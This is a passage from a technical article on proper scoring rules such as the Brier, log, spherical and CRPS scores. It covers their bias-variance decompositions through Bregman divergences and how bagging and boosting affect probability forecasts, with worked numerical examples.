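# Bagging and boosting probability forecasts: bias and variance under proper scoring rules

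## Probability forecasts, scoring rules, bagging and boosting

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to an uncertain event, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow or a 5% chance that a borrower defaults. Weather services, banks, forecasting tournaments and machine-learning classifiers all produce such forecasts, and many combine several into one. In machine learning, the two best-known ways of combining models are bagging and boosting. Bagging trains many models on resampled versions of the same data and averages their predictions. Boosting adds models one at a time, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

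When several models predict a number, such as the price of a house, the squared error of their average prediction is never larger than the average of their squared errors. Probability forecasts are harder to judge because nobody observes the true probability of rain, only whether the day turns out wet or dry. Forecasters therefore use a proper scoring rule, a loss whose expected value is lowest when the forecast equals the true probability. Squared error is one of many such rules. Does averaging have the same advantage under the others? And what happens to probabilities under boosting, which adds corrections instead of averaging?

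### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule S(q, y) turns a forecast probability q and an outcome y (1 if the event happens, 0 if not) into a number. Here that number is a loss, so lower is better. If the true probability is p, the expected loss of forecasting q is

p × S(q, 1) + (1 − p) × S(q, 0).

The rule is proper if no q gives a lower expected loss than q = p, and strictly proper if every other q gives a higher one. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) starts its history with Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. John McCarthy stated the general condition clearly in 1956.

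The table gives the three classic rules for yes/no events, with the loss for a forecast of 0.8.

| Rule | Loss | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | (q − y)² | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Log score | −ln q if y = 1; −ln(1 − q) if y = 0 | 0.223 | 1.609 |
| Spherical score | −q/r if y = 1; −(1 − q)/r if y = 0; r = √(q² + (1 − q)²) | −0.970 | −0.243 |

The spherical loss runs from −1 (a perfect forecast) to 0. The Brier loss never exceeds 1. The log loss has no upper limit, and it is infinite when a forecaster gives probability 0 to an event that then happens.

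Many forecasts concern a quantity instead of an event, for instance tomorrow's temperature. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) covers that case. Let F(x) be the forecast probability that the quantity will be at most x. For every threshold x, "at most x" is a yes/no event with its own Brier score, and the CRPS is the integral of those Brier scores over all thresholds. For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give a closed form. In loss form, with z = (y − μ)/σ, it is

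CRPS = σ × [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π],

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A forecast of 20 degrees with standard deviation 2, followed by an actual 23 degrees, gives z = 1.5 and a CRPS of 1.99 degrees. A bare forecast of 20 degrees, with no spread, would have scored 3, because the CRPS of a point forecast is its absolute error.

Published scores may not be directly comparable because papers use different conventions. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards, so their signs are the reverse of those above. They also sum the Brier score over all possible outcomes, which doubles it for a yes/no event.

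For the Brier score, a line of algebra shows why honesty is optimal. Since y² = y when y is 0 or 1, the expected loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The forecaster controls only the second term, which is zero only when q = p. Absolute error |q − y| lacks this property. With p = 0.7, an honest forecast has an expected absolute error of 0.42, while a forecast of 1 has 0.30, so a forecaster judged by absolute error would exaggerate.

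Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe, but a prize that depends on the score can remove this incentive. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, describes the football prediction tournaments of the mathematics department at York. If only the winner gets a prize, a player in second place near the end does better to state extreme probabilities and hope to get lucky.

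### Entropy plus divergence

The Brier calculation splits the expected loss into a part that depends only on the truth and a part that depends on the forecast's distance from it. Every proper scoring rule allows the same split:

expected loss = H(p) + D(p, q).

H(p), the entropy, is the expected loss of a forecaster who knows the true probability. D(p, q), the divergence, is the extra expected loss from forecasting q when the truth is p. It is never negative, and under a strictly proper rule it is zero only at q = p. For the Brier score the two parts are

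H(p) = p(1 − p) and D(p, q) = (q − p)².

For the log score they are the Shannon entropy and the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

D(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

If the true probability is p = 0.7 and the forecast is q = 0.9, the expected Brier score is 0.21 + 0.04 = 0.25 and the expected log score is 0.611 + 0.154 = 0.765, where the second term of each sum is the divergence. Swapping truth and forecast leaves the Brier divergence at 0.04 but lowers the Kullback-Leibler divergence from 0.154 to 0.116. The order of the arguments therefore matters for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and some authors, including Waghmare and Ziegel, write the forecast first. The CRPS divergence is the squared difference between two cumulative distribution functions, integrated over all thresholds, and is symmetric like the Brier divergence.

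The entropy also determines the rule. Any smooth, strictly concave function H on the interval from 0 to 1 yields a strictly proper score through the formula S(q, y) = H(q) + H′(q)(y − q). For example, H(q) = q(1 − q) gives (q − y)². The divergence is the gap at p between H and its tangent at q, which makes it a Bregman divergence, a class that includes squared distance and Kullback-Leibler divergence.

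For small errors, D(p, q) is roughly half the curvature of H times (q − p)², so a score penalizes small errors more where H is more curved. Under the Brier score the curvature is 2 everywhere. Under the log score it is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at p = 0.5 and about 21 at p = 0.05, so the log score penalizes the same small error about five times as heavily at p = 0.05. The spherical score penalizes small errors less when p is near 0 or 1, with a curvature of 2.8 at p = 0.5 and 1.2 at p = 0.05.

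Two proper rules can disagree about which of two imperfect forecasters is better. In one of MacKay's examples, Brazil plays Ghana and wins. One forecaster had given 50% to a Brazilian win, 30% to a draw and 20% to a loss, and another had given 55%, 45% and 0%. The log score favours the forecaster who said 55% (0.60 against 0.69). The Brier score, halved so that it runs from 0 to 1, narrowly favours the one who said 50% (0.19 against 0.20), because it also depends on how a forecaster spreads the remaining probability. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that such disagreements can persist even with infinite data.

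Divergences are also small compared with the luck in single outcomes, so a worse forecaster can score better in an experiment by chance. A forecaster who says 0.6 about events with true probability 0.5 has an average divergence of 0.01 per question on the Brier score, compared with an entropy of 0.25. MacKay calculates that this forecaster beats one who knows the true probabilities about 16% of the time over 100 questions, and about 2% of the time over 400.

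### Noise, bias and variance

So far the forecast q has been a fixed number. A trained model's forecast is random as well, because a different training sample would have produced a different model. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, worked out what this does to squared error. Let m be the expected outcome for a given case, f the prediction of a model trained on a random sample, and f̄ the average of f over all possible samples. Then

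y − f = (y − m) + (m − f̄) + (f̄ − f).

Square both sides and take expectations. The cross terms vanish, because y − m averages to zero whatever the training sample was, f̄ − f averages to zero over training samples, and m − f̄ is a constant. What remains is

E(y − f)² = E(y − m)² + (m − f̄)² + E(f − f̄)².

The terms on the right are the noise, the squared bias and the variance. Noise is the part that no model can remove. Squared bias measures how far the typical prediction is from the best one, and variance measures how much predictions scatter from one training sample to the next. Many authors drop the word "squared", since the square comes from squared loss and does not appear under other losses.

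Geman and colleagues illustrate the tradeoff between bias and variance with nearest-neighbour prediction, which averages the outcomes of the k most similar training cases. When k = 1, the prediction has little bias but is very sensitive to the particular training sample. When k equals the sample size, the prediction hardly varies but ignores everything specific to the case being predicted.

For a yes/no event, m is p, the noise is p(1 − p), and the result decomposes the expected Brier score. Suppose p = 0.7 and a method forecasts 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 with equal probability, depending on its training sample. The noise is 0.21, the bias is (0.6 − 0.7)² = 0.01 and the variance is 0.0267, so the expected Brier score is 0.2467. *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences* (Pfau, 2025) proves that other proper rules have their own versions of the decomposition, in which a different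 kind of centre replaces the ordinary mean.

Now average M such models, each with the same expected prediction and the same variance σ². The expected value of the average equals that of a single model, so the bias does not change. If the models err independently, the variance falls to σ²/M. Models trained on overlapping data seldom do. With a correlation of ρ between any two of them, the variance of the sum contains M variances and M(M − 1) covariances of ρσ² each, and dividing by M² gives

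ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/M.

Adding members shrinks only the second part; the first stays the same however many are added. In the example, ten independent models would lower the expected Brier score from 0.2467 to 0.2227. With ρ = 0.5, ten models lower it to 0.2347, and infinitely many lower it to 0.2333. *DeepBooTS* (2025), a paper on time-series forecasting, derives the same formula and concludes that averaging L models cuts the variance roughly by a factor of L. That holds only when the correlation is close to zero; at ρ = 0.5, ten models cut the variance by a factor of 1.8.

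The gain from averaging more models also shrinks quickly. *Diversification Across Predictors* (2026), a paper on predicting stock returns, gives the gain from adding one more model to M as σ²(1 − ρ)/(M(M + 1)) and notes that the variance formula matches that of an equally weighted portfolio of correlated assets. The second model therefore removes half of the variance that averaging can remove, while the eleventh removes less than one per cent of it.

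These formulas describe expectations over training samples. Another identity, due to Krogh and Vedelsby, holds for any set of predictions on any single case, whatever their correlations:

(q̄ − y)² = average of (qᵢ − y)² − average of (qᵢ − q̄)²,

where q̄ is the mean of the predictions qᵢ. The last term is the spread of the members around their mean. It cannot be negative, so the mean never does worse than the average member. If the forecasts are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and the event happens, the members' average loss is 0.1867, the spread is 0.0267 and the mean forecast scores 0.16. The member who said 0.8 scores 0.04, far better than the mean. The guarantee compares the mean with a typical member and does not extend to the best one.

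The classical rule applies unchanged to the Brier score because y may be 0 or 1 in this identity. It does not automatically apply to other losses. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) complain in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* that people often wrongly cite the rule as the reason all ensembles work, when this form of it requires both squared loss and the arithmetic mean.

### Bagging and boosting as procedures

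The averaging formula calls for many models from many training samples, but a practitioner usually has only one sample. Breiman (1996), in *Bagging Predictors*, proposed imitating the other samples with a procedure he called bagging, after "bootstrap aggregating". Bagging draws N cases at random, with replacement, from a training set of N cases. Some cases appear several times, and about 37% do not appear at all. It trains a model on this bootstrap sample, repeats the process perhaps 25 or 50 times, and averages the predictions. For classification, the models can vote, or the user can average their class probabilities.

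Breiman tested bagging on decision trees, which split the data by a series of yes/no questions and change a lot when the data change slightly. Bagging cut their misclassification rate by 6% to 77% on eleven data sets, and their mean squared error by 21% to 46% on five others. It left the error rates of nearest-neighbour classifiers unchanged to the first decimal on all six data sets he tried. These classifiers' predictions barely change from one bootstrap sample to the next, so there is little variance to remove.

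Bagging can even make such stable methods slightly worse. A bootstrap sample represents the population less well than the original data does, and a bagged model has the same bias as a model trained on one bootstrap sample.

In one of Breiman's experiments on simulated data, where he could compute the true class probabilities, single trees missed them by 0.189 on average and bagged trees by 0.124. This is clean evidence because it compares the estimates directly with the true probabilities, without a scoring rule. But it covers only one artificial problem, and the measure was absolute distance. On the same kind of data, he also varied the number of bootstrap samples. A single tree misclassified 29.1% of cases, ten bagged trees 21.8%, twenty-five 19.4%, and fifty or a hundred 19.3%. The error levels off much as the variance formula would suggest, although that formula is for squared error and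 applies to error rates only by analogy.

Wood and colleagues checked the squared-error account by bagging regression trees on California housing data. As they added trees, the individual trees' average bias and average variance stayed constant, and the whole improvement came from the growing spread of the trees around their mean.

Random forests lower ρ, and therefore the floor, by letting each tree consider only a few randomly chosen variables at each split. Breiman, in *Random Forests*, found that one or two variables per split usually gave close to the best results. However, the floor does not disappear, because the exact variance formula that O'Connell (2026) derives in *Random Forests as Statistical Procedures* includes a dependence term that remains even with infinitely many trees.

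Boosting fits models in sequence. In its simplest form, for a numerical target, it starts from a constant prediction, computes the residuals (outcome minus current prediction), fits a small model to them, adds that model to the running total and repeats. For example, suppose four cases, in order, have outcomes 10, 14, 20 and 28. The starting prediction is their mean, 18, and the residuals are −8, −4, 2 and 10. The best one-split tree predicts −6 for the first two cases and +6 for the last two. Adding it gives predictions of 12, 12, 24 and 24, and the mean squared error drops from 46 to 10. The new residuals are −2, 2, −4 and 4. A second one-split tree separates the last case from the rest and reduces the error to 4.7.

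A single one-split tree can output only two values, but the boosted sum already has three. Each round makes the sum more flexible, so boosting can remove bias that bagging would leave in place. However, later rounds increasingly fit noise, so the variance can grow.

Wood and colleagues ran bagging and boosting with one-split trees on synthetic classification data. The bias and variance terms of the bagged trees stayed constant as the ensemble grew, while those of AdaBoost and LogitBoost, two boosting algorithms, changed with each added tree. After each round, AdaBoost gives more weight to the training cases the ensemble gets wrong, rather than computing residuals. When the target is a probability, boosting usually adds its corrections on the scale of the logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), and the gradient of the chosen loss determines what each new model fits.

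### Calibration and bias

Calibration is a property of forecasts taken together. A forecaster is calibrated if, among the cases that received probability q, the event happens in a share q of them. To check this, analysts sort forecasts into bins and compare each bin's forecast with its observed frequency. For the Brier score the comparison is part of an exact identity:

mean Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability.

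Uncertainty is f(1 − f), where f is the overall frequency of the event. Resolution is the average squared distance between the bins' observed frequencies and f. Reliability is the average squared distance between the bins' forecasts and their observed frequencies. It measures miscalibration, so a low value is good despite the name.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain on 50 days, of which 40 are wet, and a 10% chance on another 50, of which 10 are wet. Uncertainty is 0.25, resolution 0.09 and reliability 0.01, for a mean score of 0.17. This forecaster is overconfident, and replacing 90% with 80% and 10% with 20% would lower the score to 0.16.

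Such a forecaster is biased in the everyday sense. In the bias-variance decomposition, bias is the distance, for one case, between the true probability and the centre of the forecasts that different training samples would produce. A forecaster can have either kind of bias without the other.

If every event has a true probability of 0.5, and a method forecasts 0.3 or 0.7 for each one depending on accidents in its training data, the forecasts centre on 0.5 and the bias is zero. But the method is badly miscalibrated, because events forecast at 0.7 happen only half the time. If instead half of all events have probability 0.2 and half 0.8, a method that forecasts 0.5 for everything is perfectly calibrated, since half of the events happen, but its squared bias is 0.09 for every event.

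Averaging many independent versions of the method that forecasts 0.3 or 0.7 gives 0.5, which removes both the variance and the miscalibration. Averaging does not change the method that always forecasts 0.5, so its bias of 0.09 remains.

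## Theory: bias and variance under a proper scoring rule

Suppose a method forecasts a probability of either 0.5 or 0.9 for an event, depending on its training sample. The two forecasts are equally likely, and the true probability is 0.7. The Brier score is a squared error, so its expected value is the sum of squared bias, variance and noise. The mean forecast is 0.7, so the bias is 0. The variance is 0.2² = 0.04 and the noise is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so the expected loss is 0.25.

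Under the log score, with a true probability of 0.7, the forecast 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.6931 and the forecast 0.9 has 0.7645, so the method's expected loss is 0.7288. Subtracting the noise of 0.6109 leaves 0.1180. This remainder should not be treated as variance around 0.7 with zero bias, because variance should describe only the scatter of the forecasts, and this number changes when only the truth changes. If the true probability were 0.2, the same two forecasts would lose on average 0.2436 more than a constant forecast of 0.7. For the Brier score, the corresponding figure is 0.04 whatever the truth is.

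The log score requires a different centre, 0.75. The construction that gives this centre works for every strictly proper scoring rule with a smooth entropy.

### Deriving the decomposition

Let G be a smooth, strictly convex function on the interval from 0 to 1, and let g be its slope. The Bregman divergence of G is

D(p, q) = G(p) − G(q) − g(q)(p − q).

For a proper scoring rule, G is minus the entropy H, and D is the same divergence as before. The two main cases are

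Brier score: G(q) = q² − q and g(q) = 2q − 1

Log score: G(q) = q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q) and g(q) = ln(q/(1 − q)), the logit.

Averaging H(p) + D(p, q) over training samples, with E for that average, gives

expected loss = H(p) + E D(p, q).

This step assumes that the forecast is independent of the outcome given the inputs. Now take any fixed number c between 0 and 1 and write out its divergence too:

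D(c, q) = G(c) − G(q) − g(q)(c − q).

Subtract this from D(p, q). The terms G(q) and q g(q) cancel:

D(p, q) − D(c, q) = G(p) − G(c) − g(q)(p − c).

Average over the forecasts. On the right, only g(q) is random:

E D(p, q) − E D(c, q) = G(p) − G(c) − E[g(q)](p − c).

The right-hand side would be exactly D(p, c) if E[g(q)] were equal to g(c). So choose c to make them equal, g(c) = E[g(q)]. Then E D(p, q) = D(p, c) + E D(c, q), and therefore

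expected loss = H(p) + D(p, c) + E D(c, q).

The three terms are the noise, the bias and the variance. The split E D(p, q) = D(p, c) + E D(c, q) holds for every p, because the derivation uses no property of p. Since D(p, c) is never negative, E D(p, q) is never smaller than E D(c, q). The point c therefore has the smallest expected divergence to the forecasts, which makes it the central prediction.

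In the example, the logits of 0.5 and 0.9 are 0 and 2.197. Their mean is 1.099, which corresponds to odds of 3 to 1, so c = 0.75. The bias is D(0.7, 0.75) = 0.0064. The divergences from 0.75 to the two forecasts are 0.1308 and 0.0923, and the variance is their mean, 0.1116. The bias and variance add up to the missing 0.1180.

Heskes, in *Bias-variance decompositions for likelihood-based estimators* (1998), derived the decomposition for the log score. Hansen and Heskes (2000) gave a version for the exponential family, a class of distributions that includes the normal and the Poisson. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, proved the general result for proper scoring rules for yes/no events. Pfau's proof, which is the best known, covers all Bregman divergences. He first posted it on a personal website in 2013, and he credits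 the earlier papers in the 2025 reissue. Gruber and Buettner (2023), in *Uncertainty Estimates of Predictions via a General Bias-Variance Decomposition*, extended the decomposition to strictly proper scores for forecasts of any distribution, including scores whose entropy is not differentiable.

### A mean taken after a transformation

The central prediction c solves g(c) = E[g(q)], so we can find it by transforming each forecast with g, averaging the results, and applying the inverse of g to the average. Adlam, Gupta and colleagues (2022) call c the dual mean in *Understanding the bias-variance tradeoff of Bregman divergences*. For the Brier score, g only doubles and shifts the forecasts, so c is their ordinary mean.

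For the log score, the transformation is the logarithm. With several possible outcomes, we average the logarithm of each outcome's probability over the forecasts, exponentiate, and rescale the results to sum to 1. This gives the normalised geometric mean, which for a yes/no event is the same as averaging logits. The geometric mean of 0.5 and 0.9 is 0.6708, and that of their complements, 0.5 and 0.1, is 0.2236. Dividing 0.6708 by the sum of the two means, 0.8944, again gives 0.75.

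Other proper rules have other transformations, and the table applies four of them to the same forecaster. It includes the boosting loss, which Buja and colleagues derived from the exponential loss that AdaBoost minimises. The boosting loss equals √((1 − q)/q) if the event happens and √(q/(1 − q)) if it does not. Because of rounding, the terms in a row can add up to 0.0001 more or less than the total shown.

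| Rule | g(q), up to a constant | Central prediction | Noise | Bias | Variance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | q | 0.700 | 0.2100 | 0 | 0.0400 | 0.2500 |
| Log score | ln(q/(1 − q)) | 0.750 | 0.6109 | 0.0064 | 0.1116 | 0.7288 |
| Boosting loss | (2q − 1)/√(q(1 − q)) | 0.777 | 0.9165 | 0.0187 | 0.1315 | 1.0667 |
| Spherical score | (2q − 1)/√(q² + (1 − q)²) | 0.664 | −0.7616 | 0.0015 | 0.0421 | −0.7180 |

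The forecaster is unbiased under the Brier score and biased under the other three, although the forecasts and the truth are the same in every row. So a claim that a method has low bias is incomplete without the score. Under the log score, this forecaster would be unbiased if the true probability were 0.75.

The direction of the shift depends on the shape of g. The logit gets steeper between 0.5 and 1, so the forecast of 0.9 raises the mean logit above the logit of 0.7. The boosting loss has an even steeper transformation, which puts the centre further above 0.7. For the spherical score, g flattens towards 1, so the centre falls below 0.7.

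The shift is usually modest. Bias makes up about 5% of the avoidable loss (bias plus variance) under the log score, 12% under the boosting loss and 3% under the spherical score. The shift can become extreme when forecasts reach 0 or 1, where the logarithm has no finite value. If some training samples lead to a forecast of exactly 0, the log-score centre is 0, unless others lead to a forecast of 1, in which case there is no centre. This can happen with decision trees, since a leaf that contains no events forecasts 0. In 1998 Heskes defended letting a forecast of 0 fix the centre at 0, on the Bayesian grounds that no later evidence can change a probability of zero. On this view, the property is a drawback only if the probabilities are careless estimates.

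### Why the order of the arguments matters

In D(p, q), p is the truth and q is the forecast. The truth enters the formula only through G(p), which does not involve the forecast, and as a multiplier of g(q). Averaging over outcomes therefore requires only their ordinary mean, p, which is their centre under every proper scoring rule. Because the forecast interacts with the truth through g(q), averaging over forecasts requires the mean of g(q), and the centre of the forecasts is generally not their ordinary mean.

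If the arguments of D are reversed, the terms no longer add up to the expected loss. With bias D(0.75, 0.7) and variance equal to the mean of D(0.5, 0.75) and D(0.9, 0.75), the log-score terms in the example would sum to about 0.725 instead of 0.729. Heskes (2025), in *Bias-variance decompositions*, gives a short proof that no other order can work for an asymmetric loss. For a fixed target t and a method that always predicts q, the noise and variance are zero, so the bias must equal the loss D(t, q). If the bias were D(q, t), then D(q, t) would have to equal D(t, q) for every t and q, which is true only of symmetric losses.

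An analyst could also reverse the arguments in the error itself and measure it as D(q, p). For the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the centre is then the ordinary mean of the forecasts. Heskes pointed out in 1998 that researchers seldom use this measure, because it requires the true probabilities and has no counterpart for observed outcomes.

### The variance as a Jensen gap

A different formula for the variance makes it easier to compute. Write out E D(c, q) and use E[g(q)] = g(c):

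variance = E[q g(q) − G(q)] − [c g(c) − G(c)].

The expression q g(q) − G(q) is S(q, 0), the loss of the forecast q when the event does not happen. So the variance equals the average loss of the forecasts minus the loss of the central prediction, with both losses computed for the event not happening. The same is true if the event happens, because S(q, 1) = S(q, 0) − g(q) and g at the central prediction equals the mean of g over the forecasts, so the g terms cancel.

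The example confirms this. If the event does not happen, the two forecasts have an average log loss of 1.4979, and a forecast of 0.75 has a loss of 1.3863. If it happens, the losses are 0.3993 and 0.2877. The difference is 0.1116 in both cases. With the ordinary mean of 0.7 in place of 0.75, the difference would be 0.2939 if the event does not happen and 0.0426 if it does. Wolpert (1997), in *On Bias Plus Variance*, used a formula for log scoring centred on the ordinary mean, and Heskes objected in 1998 that its variance term depends on the outcome.

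As a function of the transformed forecast s = g(q), the loss S(q, 0) is convex. Call it G*(s). Then

variance = E[G*(s)] − G*(E[s]).

Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function at the average. The variance is the gap between the two sides. Gruber and Buettner call it the Bregman information, a term they take from earlier work by Banerjee and colleagues. For the Brier score, the gap is E[q²] − (E[q])², the ordinary variance. For the log score and a yes/no event, with F for the logit, −ln(1 − q) equals ln(1 + e^F), so

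variance = E[ln(1 + e^F)] − ln(1 + e^E[F]).

In the example, the logit F is 0 or ln 9, so ln(1 + e^F) is ln 2 or ln 10, with an average of 1.4979. At the mean logit, ln 3, the function equals ln 4, or 1.3863. The difference is 0.1116, as before. With more than two outcomes, the variance is minus the logarithm of the sum of the outcomes' geometric mean probabilities before rescaling. For the two outcomes in the example, this formula also gives −ln 0.8944 = 0.1116.

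By this formula, scatter among the logits adds the most variance near F = 0, where ln(1 + e^F) bends most. The function is almost a straight line for large F, and a straight line has no Jensen gap. Logits of −1 and 1, which correspond to probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73, have a variance of 0.12. Logits of 6 and 8 are just as far apart but have a variance of only 0.0005.

Because the variance does not depend on the outcome, a forecaster can calculate it for a new case before anyone knows the result. Gruber and Buettner used it to flag images unlike those in the training data. They estimated it from the logits of several networks and discarded the images with the largest values. On severely corrupted images, they matched the accuracy on clean validation data with a threshold that discarded about 7% of the clean images. Using the classifier's own confidence instead required discarding about 14%.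 They did not compare the method with the best existing detectors, and their estimate is too low on average because it uses a finite number of networks.

### Forecasts of a numerical quantity

For the CRPS, no new theory is necessary. Let p(x) be the true probability that the quantity is at most x, q(x) the forecast of that probability, and q̄(x) the mean of q(x) over training samples. At any single threshold x, q(x) is a forecast for a yes/no event under the Brier score, with noise p(x)(1 − p(x)), bias (p(x) − q̄(x))² and variance Var q(x). Integrating over all thresholds gives

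expected CRPS = ∫ p(x)(1 − p(x)) dx + ∫ (p(x) − q̄(x))² dx + ∫ Var q(x) dx.

The central prediction is the linear pool of the forecasts, the distribution whose cumulative probability at each threshold is the mean of theirs. It can look quite different from the individual forecasts. Suppose a method forecasts a single temperature, either 18 or 22 degrees with equal chance, and the temperature is certain to be 19. The central prediction puts half its probability on 18 and half on 22. Between those values q̄(x) is 0.5 and p(x) is either 0 or 1, so the bias is 4 × 0.25 = 1. The variance is also 4 × 0.25 = 1. Their sum, 2, equals the average absolute error, since the method misses by 1 degree or by 3. The bias would be 1 even if the true temperature were 20, the midpoint of the two forecasts.

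The log score and the CRPS give different centres for the same forecasts. Heskes showed in 1998 that the log-score centre of normal forecasts is itself normal. Its inverse variance is the average of the forecasts' inverse variances, and its mean is the average of their means weighted by inverse variance, so sharper forecasts count for more. For example, a method might forecast a normal distribution with mean 20 and standard deviation 2 or one with mean 24 and standard deviation 4, with equal chance. The log-score centre then has mean 20.8 and standard deviation 2.5, while the CRPS centre is an even mixture of the two distributions, with mean 22 and standard deviation 3.7.

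The CRPS has a simple centre because its divergence is symmetric. Waghmare and Ziegel prove that, under mild conditions, the proper scoring rules with a symmetric divergence are exactly the kernel scores, up to an added term that the forecaster cannot influence. Kernel scores, which include the CRPS, have a divergence that is a squared distance between averages, so the squared-error result holds for all of them. Gruber (2025), in *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores*, also gives a version for kernel scores with a covariance term, for ensembles whose members make correlated errors.

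### Several sources of randomness

A neural network's forecast depends on its training sample and also on the random weights with which training starts. For squared error, the law of total variance separates the two sources. Adlam and colleagues proved that the same law holds for the variance of any Bregman divergence:

total variance = average variance within a training sample + variance of the samples' central predictions.

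Gruber and Buettner extended the bias-variance decomposition to forecasts of general distributions. The centres on its right-hand side must be the transformed means that belong to the scoring rule.

To illustrate the law, suppose the forecast of 0.5 or 0.9 in the example depends on both the training sample and the starting point. With training sample A, three-quarters of the starting points lead to 0.5 and the rest lead to 0.9. With sample B the shares are reversed. Both samples are equally likely, so the overall forecasts are still 0.5 or 0.9 with equal chance. Under the log score, sample A has a centre of 0.634 and a variance of 0.0905, and sample B has a centre of 0.839 and a variance of 0.0763. The average variance within a sample is 0.0834, and the variance of the two centres around 0.75 is 0.0282, which gives a total variance of 0.1116. Under the Brier score, the variance is 0.03 within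 samples and 0.01 between them.

Adlam and colleagues also showed that if a researcher has only one training sample and varies the starting weights, the variance between samples is, on average, counted as bias. In the example, the bias would appear as 0.0346 instead of 0.0064. Any experiment that estimates these terms from data risks this error.

### Which losses allow a clean decomposition

Do losses other than Bregman divergences have a decomposition like this? Heskes answered the question in 2025. In that paper a decomposition is clean if it meets four conditions:

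- The noise depends only on the distribution of the outcomes.
- The variance depends only on the distribution of the predictions.
- The bias depends only on the two centres.
- The terms add up to the expected loss.

The theorem covers continuous, nonnegative losses that are zero only when the prediction equals the target, with predictions and targets drawn from the same set of values. Any such loss with a clean decomposition has the form D(h(t), h(y)) for a target t and a prediction y, where D is a Bregman divergence and h is an invertible transformation, possibly the identity.

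The proof starts with two predictions and changes both slightly without moving their centre. The bias depends on the predictions only through the centre, so the expected loss minus the variance must stay the same for every possible target. Heskes shows that this forces the mixed second derivative of the loss, ∂²ℓ/∂t∂y, to be a product of a function of t and a function of y. Integrating that product twice gives a Bregman divergence. Squared error meets this condition because its mixed derivative is −2. The fourth power of the error has the mixed derivative −12(t − y)², which cannot be written as such a product, so it has no clean decomposition.

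Whether the converse holds depends on the set of allowed values. The squared Hellinger distance, the sum of (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)², has a clean decomposition if pᵢ and qᵢ can vary freely between 0 and 1, but not if they are probabilities that must sum to 1. Ordinary Bregman divergences, including those of the Brier and log scores, still have a clean decomposition under that constraint.

Under zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for a right one, expected loss does not always equal bias plus variance. Suppose 60% of trained models predict that an event happens and 40% predict that it does not. The majority prediction is the centre, and the variance is 0.4, the share of models that disagree with it. If the event happens, the bias is 0 and the expected loss is 0.4, which equals bias plus variance. If it does not happen, the bias is 1 and the expected loss is 0.6, but bias plus variance is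 1.4. To match the expected loss, the variance would have to be subtracted when the majority is wrong, so its contribution would depend on the outcome.

In 1998, Heskes instead treated zero-one loss as a limit of the log score in which each model gives nearly all its probability to one class. Bias and variance then add up to the expected loss, which in the example is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. But the bias of 0.2 is the difference between the two vote shares, so it no longer depends on the centre alone.

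Absolute error cannot be split into bias and variance this way either. The earlier method, which predicts 18 or 22 with equal chance, has an average absolute error of 2 for every true value between 18 and 22. Its variance is also 2, whichever point in that range is taken as the centre. The bias would therefore have to be zero for every true value in the range, which is impossible because a single centre cannot equal all of them.

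The CRPS has a clean bias-variance decomposition, and the CRPS of a point forecast is its absolute error. Absolute error therefore has a decomposition if the centre of the forecasts may be a probability distribution, but not if it must be a single number. For example, the centre of the point forecasts 18 and 22 is their even mixture, which gives a bias of 1 and a variance of 1 for every true value between them.

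Some classifiers output a score that can be any real number. Its sign gives the class and its size gives the confidence. The losses for these classifiers do not meet the theorem's condition that predictions and targets take values in the same set. *Bias-Variance Decompositions for Margin Losses* (2022) covers these losses. According to Heskes, those for which it finds a clean decomposition all have an underlying Bregman divergence.

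The central prediction may be one that no single trained model could make. For example, the squared-error centre of many one-split trees is their average, which usually takes more than two values. The bias of such trees is therefore not the error of the best one-split tree.

### When forecasts carry information about the outcome

The decomposition averages over outcomes and forecasts separately, which is valid only if the forecast is independent of the outcome given the inputs. This condition holds when a model trained on past cases forecasts a new one, because the new outcome did not influence its training. It fails when a model is scored on its own training cases, or when a person making a forecast knows something about the event that the inputs leave out.

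The size of the error follows from the form of a proper scoring rule. The forecast and the outcome meet only in the product −g(q)y, so without independence

expected loss = noise + bias + variance − Cov(g(q), y).

The earlier forecaster, who says 0.5 or 0.9 about events that happen 70% of the time, may have information about which events will happen. If the event happens in 90% of cases when the forecast is 0.9 and in half of them when it is 0.5, the noise, bias and variance stay the same, but the covariance term lowers the expected Brier score from 0.25 to 0.17 and the expected log score from 0.7288 to 0.5091. Both scores are below the noise, 0.21 and 0.6109, because the noise is irreducible only for someone who knows nothing beyond the listed inputs.

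In 1997, Wolpert derived corrections for quadratic and log scoring that account for the covariance between the learning algorithm and the possible targets. Wolpert concluded that the bias-variance tradeoff is really a tradeoff between bias, variance and covariance.

One remedy is to add the forecaster's private information to the inputs. The true probability is then 0.9 or 0.5, the forecasts are perfect, and all of the 0.17 is noise. This is awkward when many forecasters each know different things. The bias-information-noise model of forecasting tournaments instead gives information its own term.

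## Theory: when averaging probabilities lowers the expected loss

The bias-variance decomposition fails when forecasts use private information, because they are then no longer independent of the outcome. The simplest argument for averaging still holds, because it uses no true probability and assumes nothing about where the forecasts came from. It requires only that the loss be convex in the forecast probability, which is true of the Brier and log scores but not of all proper scoring rules.

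### The average forecast against the average member

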